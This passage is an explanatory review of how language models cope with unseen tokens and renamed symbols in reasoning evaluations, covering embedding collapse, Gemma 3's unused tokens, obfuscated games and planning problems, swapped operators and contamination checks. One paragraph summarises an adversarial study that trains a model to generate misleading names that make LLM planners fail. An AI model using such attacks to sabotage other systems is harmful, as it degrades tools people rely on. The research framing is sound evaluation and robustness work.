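Many models, including Gemma 3, use a single table for embeddings and unembeddings, so a token with a poor row is hard for the model both to read and to write. Işık and Li (2026) point out in *Names Don't Matter* that a fixed table has no row for a token outside the vocabulary. Software usually handles this by splitting an unknown character into smaller pieces that have rows. Researchers who study unseen tokens therefore use ones that have a row but never occur in the training text.

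### Recognising a pattern is easier than writing a symbol

Some tasks use unseen symbols only in the question. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied such tasks in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* In the simplest task, the network outputs +1 if two symbols are the same and −1 if they are different. For example, it might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then be tested on CC and CD.

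A transformer can provably learn to classify the unseen pairs correctly, given enough training examples with enough different symbols. A transformer compares the tokens in a text with one another, and the first symbol matches the second in CC just as it does in AA. The network can learn to respond to the match without having learned anything about C. Fully connected networks, an older design without this comparison, fail at the task however much data they train on.

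The proof measures the variety of the training data by a number ρ, which is one divided by the chance that the most common symbol appears in an example. If each example uses two different symbols drawn evenly from 1,000, each symbol has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in an example, so ρ is 500. One part of the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√ρ, so halving that part takes four times as many symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe the training data required even for simple tasks as "astonishingly large".

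Writing an unseen symbol is harder. Suppose a network only has to repeat its input, and trains on A → A, B → B and C → C. Given D, it should write D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the first steps of training on the other letters help less with D as embeddings get longer. Long random embeddings are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a change that helps the network copy A has almost no effect on D. The proof covers only the start of training in a network with one attention layer, but copying also got worse in their experiments as the embeddings grew. They fixed the problem by adding one adjustable number to each attention head, which lets the head pass an input embedding straight through to the output.

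If an evaluator tries to avoid this difficulty by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether `~ {` is the right answer, the model must still tell the symbols apart. The proof for classification assumes it can, because the proof leaves the embeddings at their random starting values, where C and D are clearly different. In an ordinary model, training changes the embeddings.

### Why unseen tokens become alike

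Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that training can make the rows of unseen tokens almost identical. Each training step makes the token that came next more probable and all the others less probable. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training only makes it less probable, and changes the rows of all unseen tokens in much the same way. Developers also commonly apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step, and nothing in the training text makes the rows of unseen tokens different again.

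The central lemma concerns the distance between the unembeddings of two unseen tokens, before and after one training step:

`new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance`

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight decay strength, r is the maximum length of the output vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The distance must shrink whenever r²p < λ. A model that fits its training data well gives unseen tokens almost no probability, so p falls towards zero and the condition eventually holds.

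For example, if η = 0.1, λ = 0.01, r² = 100 and p = 0.00001, then r²p is 0.001, which is less than λ, and each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.9991. At most 41% of the distance remains after 1,000 such steps, and about 1% after 5,000. If p were 0.001, the factor would be 1.009, so the lemma would not guarantee that the distance shrinks.

The lemma's condition is stricter than necessary because it also covers the possibility that training pushes two unseen tokens apart. When the tokens differ in probability, training pushes the more probable one down harder, which tends to bring them together. This tendency may explain why Lazić and colleagues found that unseen tokens became more alike than seen ones even without weight decay, a case in which the lemma does not guarantee any shrinking.

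The lemma applies to plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use a more complicated method called AdamW. So Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers with AdamW and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. They measured the cosine similarity between the unseen tokens' vectors (lists of numbers), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. When the network normalised its output vector, as modern models generally do, the unseen tokens' vectors ended up pointing in nearly the same direction.

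### Logic problems with unseen names

To see how this affects reasoning, Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems. A problem might consist of the rule "if A then B", the fact A, and the question of whether B is true. The model wrote out each reasoning step before answering yes or no. Problems had 5 to 20 names like A and B, each a single token. The training names came from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600.

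The researchers tested each model on 2,048 problems with familiar names, then with an unseen name in the question, and then with unseen names throughout. They also tried several remedies. One added copying heads, which are extra attention heads that pass on a token's original embedding so that the model can write the token without first sending it through every layer. Another froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, and a third periodically reset them to new random values.

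Every version did well with familiar names. Lazić and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them, but describe these outcomes for unseen names.

| Embeddings during training | Standard model | With copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails even with one unseen name | Can handle one unseen name after training on enough different names, but fails when all are unseen |
| Frozen | Works | Works, with higher accuracy or fewer training names |
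| Reset every 100 steps | Works after training on enough different names | Works |
| Reset every 100 steps, but only for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails after the resets stop | Works, except with the smallest set of names |

In one problem, the rules included "if enchanting then X", where X stands for an unseen token. Enchanting was a fact, and the question was whether X was true. A standard model should have copied the rule and added X to its list of facts, but it wrote "if enchanting then perfect", later wrote "if enchanting then ugliest", and answered no. The model had learned never to write X, but an evaluator who saw only the answer might conclude that it couldn't apply a one-step rule.

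Copying heads solve that problem but don't help a model distinguish several unseen names. Training on a wider variety of names helps, though a model may still lose the ability to handle an unseen one. Among the models with copying heads, all those trained on 600 or more names could handle one unseen name early in training, but only the one trained on 9,600 could still do so at the end.

Collapse doesn't explain all of these results. With copying heads and temporary resets, the unseen tokens reached a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the models could usually tell them apart. The models also generalised worse when Lazić and colleagues froze or reset only the embeddings of the names than when they froze or reset those of every token, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

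Developers of general-purpose models have little reason to freeze embeddings, because freezing them made small transformers considerably worse at predicting ordinary web text, whereas copying heads made them slightly better.

### The unused tokens in Gemma 3

Google left 99 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary unused so that other developers could give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared them with 100 randomly chosen tokens that the models use. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group for the versions Google trained to follow instructions.

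| Model | Unused tokens | Used tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

A similarity of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, and 0.24 to about 76 degrees. The unused tokens are therefore fairly close together in the smallest model but well apart in the two largest. "Collapse" is a strong word for what happened in those two, although their unused tokens are still much more alike than ordinary ones.

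Lazić and colleagues then trained the 1B model further on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the names were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 when they were unused tokens. Collapse may have caused the delay, but the model had also already learned about adjectives and letters, which gave them an advantage. Letters gave the steadiest results, perhaps because they are so often used as variable names in the training data.

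Rare tokens may have a milder form of the same problem. When Google trained the 1B model to follow instructions, the similarity between two fragments of web code rose from −0.044 to 0.273. Lazić and colleagues suspect that such fragments seldom appeared in that training, but doubt that the change did much harm.

Building a new symbol from several familiar tokens avoids collapse but causes other errors. Small models trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to cut longer names short.

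### Familiar tokens in new roles

A model may have trouble with a familiar token when it appears in a new role. Işık and Li trained small transformers to find values that make a logical formula true, using five letters as variable names. In one version of the training data, they renamed the variables so that the letters always first appeared in the same order. This lowered a standard transformer's accuracy from 96% to 42%, although the model had seen all five letters many times.

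They also designed a transformer that can't depend on names. It processes one copy of the problem for each name, giving that name one fixed embedding while all the other names share another. The copies use the same weights, so renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies, which doesn't affect the result. After training on the renamed data, this network scored 98%. It can only write names that occur in the problem, but printing the alphabet there would include every possible answer. The computation it needs also grows with every name added.

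Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, but some do treat arbitrary tokens as variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on patterns made of random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest". The pattern here is ABA, so the model should continue "ks ixe" with "ks". The tokens are familiar, but the model can hardly have learned from its training text that these particular ones belong together. Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples. With ten examples, every model was nearly perfect except the four versions of OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2.

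Yang and colleagues identified the three groups of attention heads that Wessel later examined. To find the first group, which turns words into variables, they wrote two prompts that both continue with "ks", one following the pattern ABA and the other ABB. They recorded the activity of individual heads on the ABB prompt and inserted it while the model processed the ABA prompt. For some heads, this shifted the answer from "ks" towards "ixe". Since "ks" was the right answer to both prompts, the inserted activity must have carried the word's role rather than the word itself.

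When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost zero. Switching off other heads had this effect only when nearly all of them were off. They also trained a simple program to read the pattern, ABA or ABB, from the activity of the first two groups of heads. It was over 98% accurate on tokens it had never trained on. But the activity also contained some information about which tokens were in the prompt, so the variables weren't completely abstract.

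Wessel traced the same three stages in three model families. According to *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), even a two-layer network can learn this kind of abstract pattern.

### Does a model have a general idea of "next"?

ABA and ABB depend only on which tokens are the same, but an alphabet puzzle also depends on the order of the alphabet. The evidence that models represent order abstractly is weaker. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string analogies with successors and predecessors. However, in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found no general representation of "next" or "previous" in Llama 3.1. This finding is the evidence behind Stevenson and colleagues' suggestion that models lack a flexible concept of an alphabet. Claire Stevenson worked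 on both studies.

Opiełka and colleagues reasoned that a model with an abstract concept should represent it the same way whatever the question's format. They posed antonym questions in English, in French and as multiple choice, then compared the activity of the model's attention heads. A few heads responded similarly to antonyms in all three formats and differently to other relations. On a scale where 1 means a head's activity groups prompts perfectly by relation, the best head scored 0.75 for verbal relations, but no head scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous".

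The 70B model could still answer many questions about order. It was 98% accurate on lists it knew, such as the days of the week, and 62% accurate when it had to find the item just before or after a star in a random sequence. It seems to have used different methods for different kinds of list.

Opiełka and colleagues then gave this model 20 successor puzzles in each of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets.

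| Alphabet | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Latin | 35% | 4% |
| 2 letters moved | 10% | 4% |
| 5 letters moved | 5% | 4% |
| 10 letters moved | 0% | 4% |
| 20 letters moved | 0% | 4% |
| Symbols | 15% | 10% |

Opiełka and colleagues concluded that models struggle to generalise to new alphabets because they lack a reusable concept of "next". The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The model solved only seven of the 20 puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so it had trouble with something besides the new order. Its three right answers with symbols are hard to distinguish from the two expected by guessing. The researchers also looked only for linear representations, the simplest kind, in two models from one family. A model could represent "next" in a more complicated way that their method would miss.

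The two studies are compatible. A model could have a general mechanism for storing and retrieving arbitrary tokens but no single representation of the step from one item in a list to the next. Such a model would repeat a punctuation mark correctly but fail to find its successor, which is the pattern Stevenson and colleagues observed.

### Why evaluators use familiar characters

Evaluators usually put ordinary characters in an unfamiliar role, rather than using a rare script or random strings, because a model is much less likely to have trouble telling familiar characters apart or writing them.

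The disadvantage is that the test no longer shows whether a model can handle a new symbol. The model already has an embedding for `{`, shaped by the computer code in its training data, and that embedding contains associations unrelated to the puzzle.

These associations can affect answers even when accuracy is high. Işık and Li gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the logic problems with up to five letters as names, and 99.7% of its answers were correct. They then renamed the letters in every possible way and checked whether its answers changed only in the names. On problems with five letters, its consistency score was 1%, so nearly every renaming changed more than the names. Many of these answers could still be correct, because a formula can be true under several sets of values. Some of the variation may also be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But an evaluator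 who tries only one assignment of characters to places in the alphabet can't tell how much the result depends on that choice.

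## Which replacement symbols disturb the task least?

An evaluator who changes the alphabet wants to stop the solver from relying on what it already knows, without making the puzzle harder in some other way. No kind of symbol does this perfectly. The table lists six kinds that researchers have used, some in alphabet puzzles and others in tests with games, plans or computer programs.

| Replacement | Example | What it takes away | What it may add |
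|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | `% ! ^` | The known order and the role of a letter | Clashes with the punctuation of the question |
| A rare script | Caucasian Albanian letters | Nearly all associations | Several tokens per letter, and little practice in reading or writing them |
| Random strings | `Uivv5E` | Meaning | Several tokens per item, so more to copy |
| Numbered placeholders | `term12` | Meaning | Names that look alike, and an order of their own |
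| Ordinary words | `forest` | The original meaning | Other meanings, which may mislead |
| Familiar signs with swapped meanings | `+` for subtraction | The usual meaning of the sign | Interference from that meaning |

Numbered placeholders are a particularly poor choice for an alphabet. If the list runs term1, term2, term3, the solver can find a successor by adding one, without looking at the list. If the evaluator shuffles them so that term7 follows term2, the numbers interfere just as the usual letter order does in a shuffled Latin alphabet. Placeholders make more sense where order doesn't matter, as in the planning test in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), which uses names such as act3 and pred7. Even these names keep a little meaning, because they show which items are actions and which are predicates (properties or relations).

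### Thirty-five games with new names

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a problem while keeping its structure. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk compared three kinds of obfuscation in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026). They gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a formal language. A rule might state that a square becomes empty when a player moves a piece from it. The models had to work out the state of the game after five moves. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every fact about that state and nothing else.

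The researchers then renamed everything except the language's own keywords. For instance, the word "cell" became `term12`, `openvessel` or `AoinIj6`. The table shows how often each model's answer was fully correct.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
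| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Every model did best with the original names and worst with dictionary words. Random strings were better than placeholders for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, but slightly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS. Scores for single games differ in steps of 5%, which suggests 20 sequences of moves per game, or 700 in all. If so, placeholders were ahead by 11 sequences for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by three for GPT-OSS, too small a lead to justify preferring either kind of symbol.

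The drop in score depended more on the model than on the kind of name. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 points with the names that worked best for it, while GPT-OSS lost 31.

The ranking also depends on how the evaluator scores partly correct answers. Świechowski and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts the answer shares with the correct state by the number of facts in either. If the correct state has ten facts and the answer contains nine of them plus one wrong one, the index is 9/11, or 0.82. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.898 with random strings, 0.865 with the original names, 0.852 with words and 0.822 with placeholders.

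Formatting errors may explain some of this. Answers that the software couldn't read scored zero, even if their content was right. In the game battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly made formatting mistakes although it had identified the right facts. With the original names, it scored 0.300 on both measures in that game, as it would if 30% of its answers were perfect and the rest unreadable. A few games like this can shift an average for reasons unrelated to the names.

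Świechowski and colleagues suggest that words confuse models because their everyday meanings conflict with the rules, that `term12` and `term13` are easy to mix up, and that random strings are easier to track because each looks different. The study didn't test these explanations. The first also fits the materials poorly, because the dictionary words include run-together compounds, such as `calmcompass` for "opponent", and the meaning of "calm compass" doesn't obviously contradict any rule of a game. The length of the compounds might be the problem instead.

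The researchers also used only one set of names of each kind, so "cell" was `openvessel` in every game. An unlucky choice of names would have lowered scores in every game that used them.

New names did more harm when the model had to keep track of them for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten. Short letter-string puzzles require less tracking, so new names may do less harm there.

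### Random names and misleading names

Newer models handle random strings better, though not equally well. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new planning problems, where the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They then replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings.

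| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy on the renamed problems, but it used many more reasoning tokens on them, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. It might have got more of them wrong under a lower limit, so an evaluator who compares alphabets should check that the token limit isn't causing the difference in accuracy.

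Random strings also leave the structure of a problem visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight types of problem after renaming, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and never recognised the others. Recognising the type doesn't seem to have kept its score from falling, however. The number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 on the four types it recognised, and from 141 to 134 on the rest.

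Names chosen to mislead can do far more damage than random ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to invent replacement names for planning problems. They rewarded it when another model's plan failed, and gave it a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names reduced planning success by over 70%, more than random renaming did. The renaming left the problems as solvable as before and would not have affected a conventional planning program.

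Evaluators who pick words for an alphabet may mislead people by accident, so a result from one list of words is weak evidence about words in general. Drawing several lists at random would show how much the scores vary from list to list.

Ordinary words have another drawback if the puzzle concerns the letters inside them. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared English words with random strings in tasks such as counting characters. Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, but random strings were easier in 23 of them. The proposed reason is that software packs English words into fewer tokens, which hides the letters. One model counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has ten, after the software had split it into "unde", "cl" and "ared". This wouldn't matter if each symbol in the alphabet were a whole word, because the solver would never have to look at its letters.

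### Swapped operators and a rare script

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is worse to give a familiar sign a new meaning or to use a sign with hardly any associations. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of the programming language C, together with its complete rules. The models had to state the final value of every variable.

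One change swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that plus meant minus, "less than" meant "greater than", and 7 + 2 came to 5. The other replaced the operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely encountered script. An unfamiliar letter then meant addition, so placing it between 7 and 2 still gave 9.

The next table shows the percentage of 162 programs for which each model got every value right. The last four models aren't built to reason at length, so their scores come from a prompt with instructions to reason step by step.

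| Model | Usual signs | Swapped meanings | Albanian letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 4 | 41 |
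| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 3 | 27 |

Swapped meanings were worse than Albanian letters for every model in the table, and seven of the 11 models fell to 4% or less. The number of changed symbols can't explain this, because the Albanian letters replaced more symbols, including the equals sign and words such as "while". The models probably kept using the ordinary meaning of plus. GPT-3.5 seems to have made a similar mistake when it used the usual alphabetical order even though the Latin alphabet had been slightly shuffled.

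These scores come from rules written in a notation that spells out every small step of a calculation. Some results changed a lot when Thimmaiah and colleagues used a coarser notation. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B's score rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher with swapped meanings (97%) than with Albanian letters (94%).

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with much longer programs. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual signs, 47% with Albanian letters and 39% with swapped meanings. A model can therefore score almost perfectly with replacement symbols on short problems but still lose accuracy with them on harder ones.

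The models seem to have understood the altered rules. In a separate check, they had to match a rule to its description in words, choosing from five options, and most were nearly perfect in all three versions. But this check, like the main task, only required them to read the Albanian letters. The answers consisted of variable names and numbers. An alphabet puzzle also requires writing the symbols, so these results may understate the trouble a rare script would cause there.

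Rare letters also take up more tokens. For GPT-4o-mini, the median length of a short program rose from 81 to 142 tokens. To test whether the extra tokens caused the low scores, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the Albanian letters with symbols that are each a single token for that model.

| GPT-4o-mini | Albanian letters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step notation | 8.4% | 7.0% |
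| Small-step notation, reasoning step by step | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| Coarser notation | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Coarser notation, reasoning step by step | 18.1% | 16.9% |

The scores fell slightly in this control. If splitting had been the main problem, they should have risen towards the scores with the usual signs, which were 65% with step-by-step reasoning in the small-step notation. Splitting into tokens therefore doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's low scores in this task, but the control tested only this model, and splitting may matter more when a model has to write the symbols.

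One discrepancy in the control is unexplained. With Albanian letters, step-by-step reasoning and the coarser notation, GPT-4o-mini scored 38% in the main results but 18.1% in the control, under what should be the same conditions. The comparison between the two kinds of symbol still holds if both sets of runs used the same procedure, but the gap between the two scores is much larger than any effect of the symbols.

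### When a symbol clashes with the question

A symbol can also disturb the task when the question already uses it for something else. Stevenson and colleagues tried five wordings before their main experiment. In the table, A, B and C stand for the strings in the puzzle.

| Wording | Claude 3.5 | Gemma-2 27B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A changes to B, what does C change to? | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
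| A is to B, as C is to ? | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| A → B, then C → on a new line | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| "Let's try to complete the pattern:", then [A] [B] and [C] [ | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| [A] [B], then [C] [ on a new line | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Every model's score is a multiple of 1/17, which fits the 15 puzzles plus the two practice ones. Claude therefore got 15 out of 17 right with its best wording and 9 with its worst. That is a large difference for a change that doesn't alter the puzzle, although the sample is small.

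Stevenson and colleagues blame the square brackets for the fourth wording's weaker results with symbols. This is plausible because a bracket next to `{` and `^` looks like another symbol, even though the symbol list contains no square brackets. The published scores can't confirm it because they combine the three alphabets, and the models did worse with symbols anyway. The wording with arrows, which has no brackets, averaged only 4 points more.

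The clash is worse when the same character appears in both the alphabet and the question. Take the symbol list as printed, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`, and the second wording:

`* @` is to `* %`, as `{ ?` is to ?

The first question mark is the tenth symbol of the alphabet, and the last marks the gap. The answer is `{ =`, because `=` follows `?` in the list. A solver that reads both question marks as gaps has only `{` to work with and can't find the answer, even if it understands the rule. The first wording is clearer, but "what does `{ ?` change to?" still ends with a question mark, which is also a symbol in the alphabet.

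Stevenson and colleagues' puzzles never use the question mark, and their expected answers skip it in the order, so this clash probably had little effect on the scores. The puzzles also avoid the notation that psychologists often use for analogies, `a b : a c :: g h : ?`, in which the second symbol puzzle would read `% ! : % % ^ ^ :: = : : ?`. The solver would have to work out that the first colon after the equals sign is part of the string and the second is a separator.

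Clashes can also occur in the evaluator's software. Świechowski and colleagues, for example, use curly brackets to mark where a program should insert the rules and moves. An alphabet that contains `{` could make such a program misread the text, and the model might then receive a damaged list. Saving the exact text sent to the model makes this easy to spot.

Separators can affect scores even when they don't appear in the alphabet being tested. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) showed that changing only the character between solved examples in a prompt could put any of the tested models in first place. Naming the separator in the prompt consistently improved performance. An evaluator comparing alphabets should therefore use the same separators throughout, and choose ones that appear in none of the alphabets.

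### Checking a set of symbols before the test

For most alphabet tests, the safest choice is a set of familiar single characters, in random order, that the question doesn't use for anything else. Random strings are a reasonable alternative when there aren't enough suitable characters. The evidence for this ranking is indirect, because models in the studies of games, plans and programs didn't have to learn an order of symbols. Any candidate set is therefore worth checking in four ways.

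1. Count the tokens. Put the whole question through each model's tokenizer, since spaces and neighbouring characters can change how it splits a symbol. Ideally, every symbol takes one token. If some take more, the limit on the length of an answer has to leave room for the longest correct one.
2. Make sure that the symbols are distinct. A child may confuse a hyphen with a dash, and a model may confuse names that share most of their tokens. Tokens that never occurred in training are risky for the same reason.
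3. Look for clashes. Search for each symbol in the instructions, the separators and the code that reads the answers. Changing the list is usually easier than explaining to the solver which question mark is which.
4. Ask the model to copy the list, and then several strings of the same symbols in random order. A model may reproduce a familiar sequence, such as punctuation in character-code order, partly from memory, so the random strings are the better test. A limit of 10 tokens, like the one in Stevenson and colleagues' experiment, is too short for copying a list of 12 symbols. If the model drops or changes a symbol, replace that symbol before starting the analogies.

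## How can an evaluator tell whether a condition was in the training data?

Developers seldom publish their training data, so an evaluator has to look for indirect signs that a condition was in it. The signs depend on whether the data contained the symbols, their order, the task in that alphabet, or the exact test questions.

| What the model may have met | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
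| The symbols | `{` in computer code | The tokenizer's vocabulary and a copying test |
| Their order | The Greek alphabet | The model continues the list from its first few symbols, or solves puzzles when the list is missing |
| The task in that alphabet | Analogies in a shuffled alphabet | Public papers and code, or a developer's own account of its training tasks |
| The exact test items | A published puzzle with its answer | Higher scores on published items than on new ones of the same kind |

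Most of these signs can show that a model has seen something in training, but not that it hasn't. Suppose an evaluator types the first six letters of a shuffled alphabet and the model correctly supplies the next four. With 20 letters left, the chance of guessing those four in order is 1 in 116,280, so the model has almost certainly seen that alphabet. If the model fails, it may still have learned something from the alphabet without being able to recite it.

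The claim that a model has not seen a condition is usually an assumption. When Webb and colleagues first tested GPT-3, they asked it whether it knew the puzzles. Hodel and West thought this was weak evidence, so they asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string problems, and it supplied them. They admitted that this was only circumstantial evidence about GPT-3, since ChatGPT had trained on more data. They also thought that, even with access to the training data, it would be nearly impossible to rule out every example and variation.

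Dates are better evidence, because a model can't have trained on a puzzle that nobody had written yet. Webb and colleagues replied that they had designed their digit matrices and several other puzzles from scratch. This is a good argument for a model trained before the puzzles came out, but it gets weaker with every later model.

### One shuffled alphabet in three studies

Hodel and West's alphabet shows how a condition that was once new can later enter training data. Written without spaces, the alphabet is `xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse`. Hodel and West first posted their response to Webb and colleagues in August 2023, and the May 2024 version prints the alphabet and links to public code.

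Webb and colleagues print the same 26 letters in the same order. They downloaded the problems with a step of two from Hodel and West's repository, used code from that repository to generate the problems with a step of one, and put their own code online. Long and colleagues reused this benchmark in 2026, very probably with the same alphabet. They don't print the order, and the short illustrative examples in their paper assume a different one, but they used a single fixed order and the same number of problems for each rule and step size.

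By then the order had been public for about two years. Any of the five models could have been trained on it and on the problems, but that doesn't show that any of them were. A developer may have filtered the pages out, and even if not, a few copies among trillions of tokens may have had no useful effect. Every prompt also includes the order, so a model doesn't need to recall it from training. Recall would help only if it made the search easier, as it presumably does in the Latin alphabet.

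The scores give some evidence against memorised answers for two models. GPT-5.4 made extra mistakes at low reasoning effort, which would be odd if it was recalling stored answers. Qwen3.8-27B failed on a single rule, broken sequences, which a model that had memorised the whole set wouldn't do. Neither result is much evidence about whether the models knew the order.

An evaluator could determine whether exposure during training helped by testing the model on newly ordered alphabets. The 26 letters can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, so a random order is almost certainly new. The evaluator would compare three conditions.

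| Alphabet | Problems | What the model could already know |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | The format, the order and the answers |
| Published | New | The format and the order |
| Fresh | New | The format |

If a model does worse on new problems in the published alphabet than on the published problems, it has probably memorised some answers. If it does worse still in fresh alphabets, it has probably learned the order of the published alphabet. If all three scores are equal, the model gained no measurable advantage from whatever it saw in training.

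Problems in a fresh alphabet should use the same letter positions as problems in the published one. In Hodel and West's published alphabet, `x y l k → x y l b` replaces the fourth letter of the alphabet with the sixth. If a fresh alphabet begins `p h d w s m`, the matching change is `p h d w → p h d m`. The evaluator also needs several fresh alphabets, since some orders may be easier than others. Hodel and West's alphabet keeps two pairs of neighbours from the ordinary alphabet, x y and o p, while a random order keeps about one on average.

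With 600 problems in each condition, a drop of three percentage points from GPT-5.4's score would probably be distinguishable from chance variation. Long and colleagues list other alphabets as future work, and there seems to be no published comparison of this kind for the 2026 models.

### Ciphers that are common online

Shift ciphers provide the clearest evidence that exposure can matter. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How" into "Ipx". The solver decodes this by replacing each letter with its predecessor, as in some letter-string analogies.

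Shift ciphers suit this purpose because some shifts are much more common online than others for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while tutorials tend to use shifts of 1 and 3. Julius Caesar is supposed to have used 3.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift from 1 to 25. They gave it the shift and one example.

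| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | Under 3% |

A person who can count back one place and three places can also count back two. GPT-4 evidently used something more specific than a general method for counting through the alphabet, although it answered without writing out the steps.

Difficulty and familiarity are harder to separate in sorting. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which might be because working backwards is harder. To check, McCoy and colleagues also asked it to sort numbers, and it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. These accuracies follow the frequencies in C4, a large public collection of web text, where alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while the two orders for numbers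 come up about equally often.

The answer can also be more or less familiar. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of improbable words in a jumbled order. When a model can't reliably work out a letter, it tends to fill in likely text. The same may happen in alphabet puzzles, because `i j k l m` is a more common sequence than `t n j r q`. If a model scores lower on a shuffled alphabet, part of the drop could therefore be because the answers look unlikely. Comparing published and fresh alphabets mostly avoids this problem, since both produce strings that look random.

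These effects were weaker in reasoning models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better at 13 when the answer was less probable. It also sorted words equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, except when every word in the list began with i, where it did better at alphabetical order.

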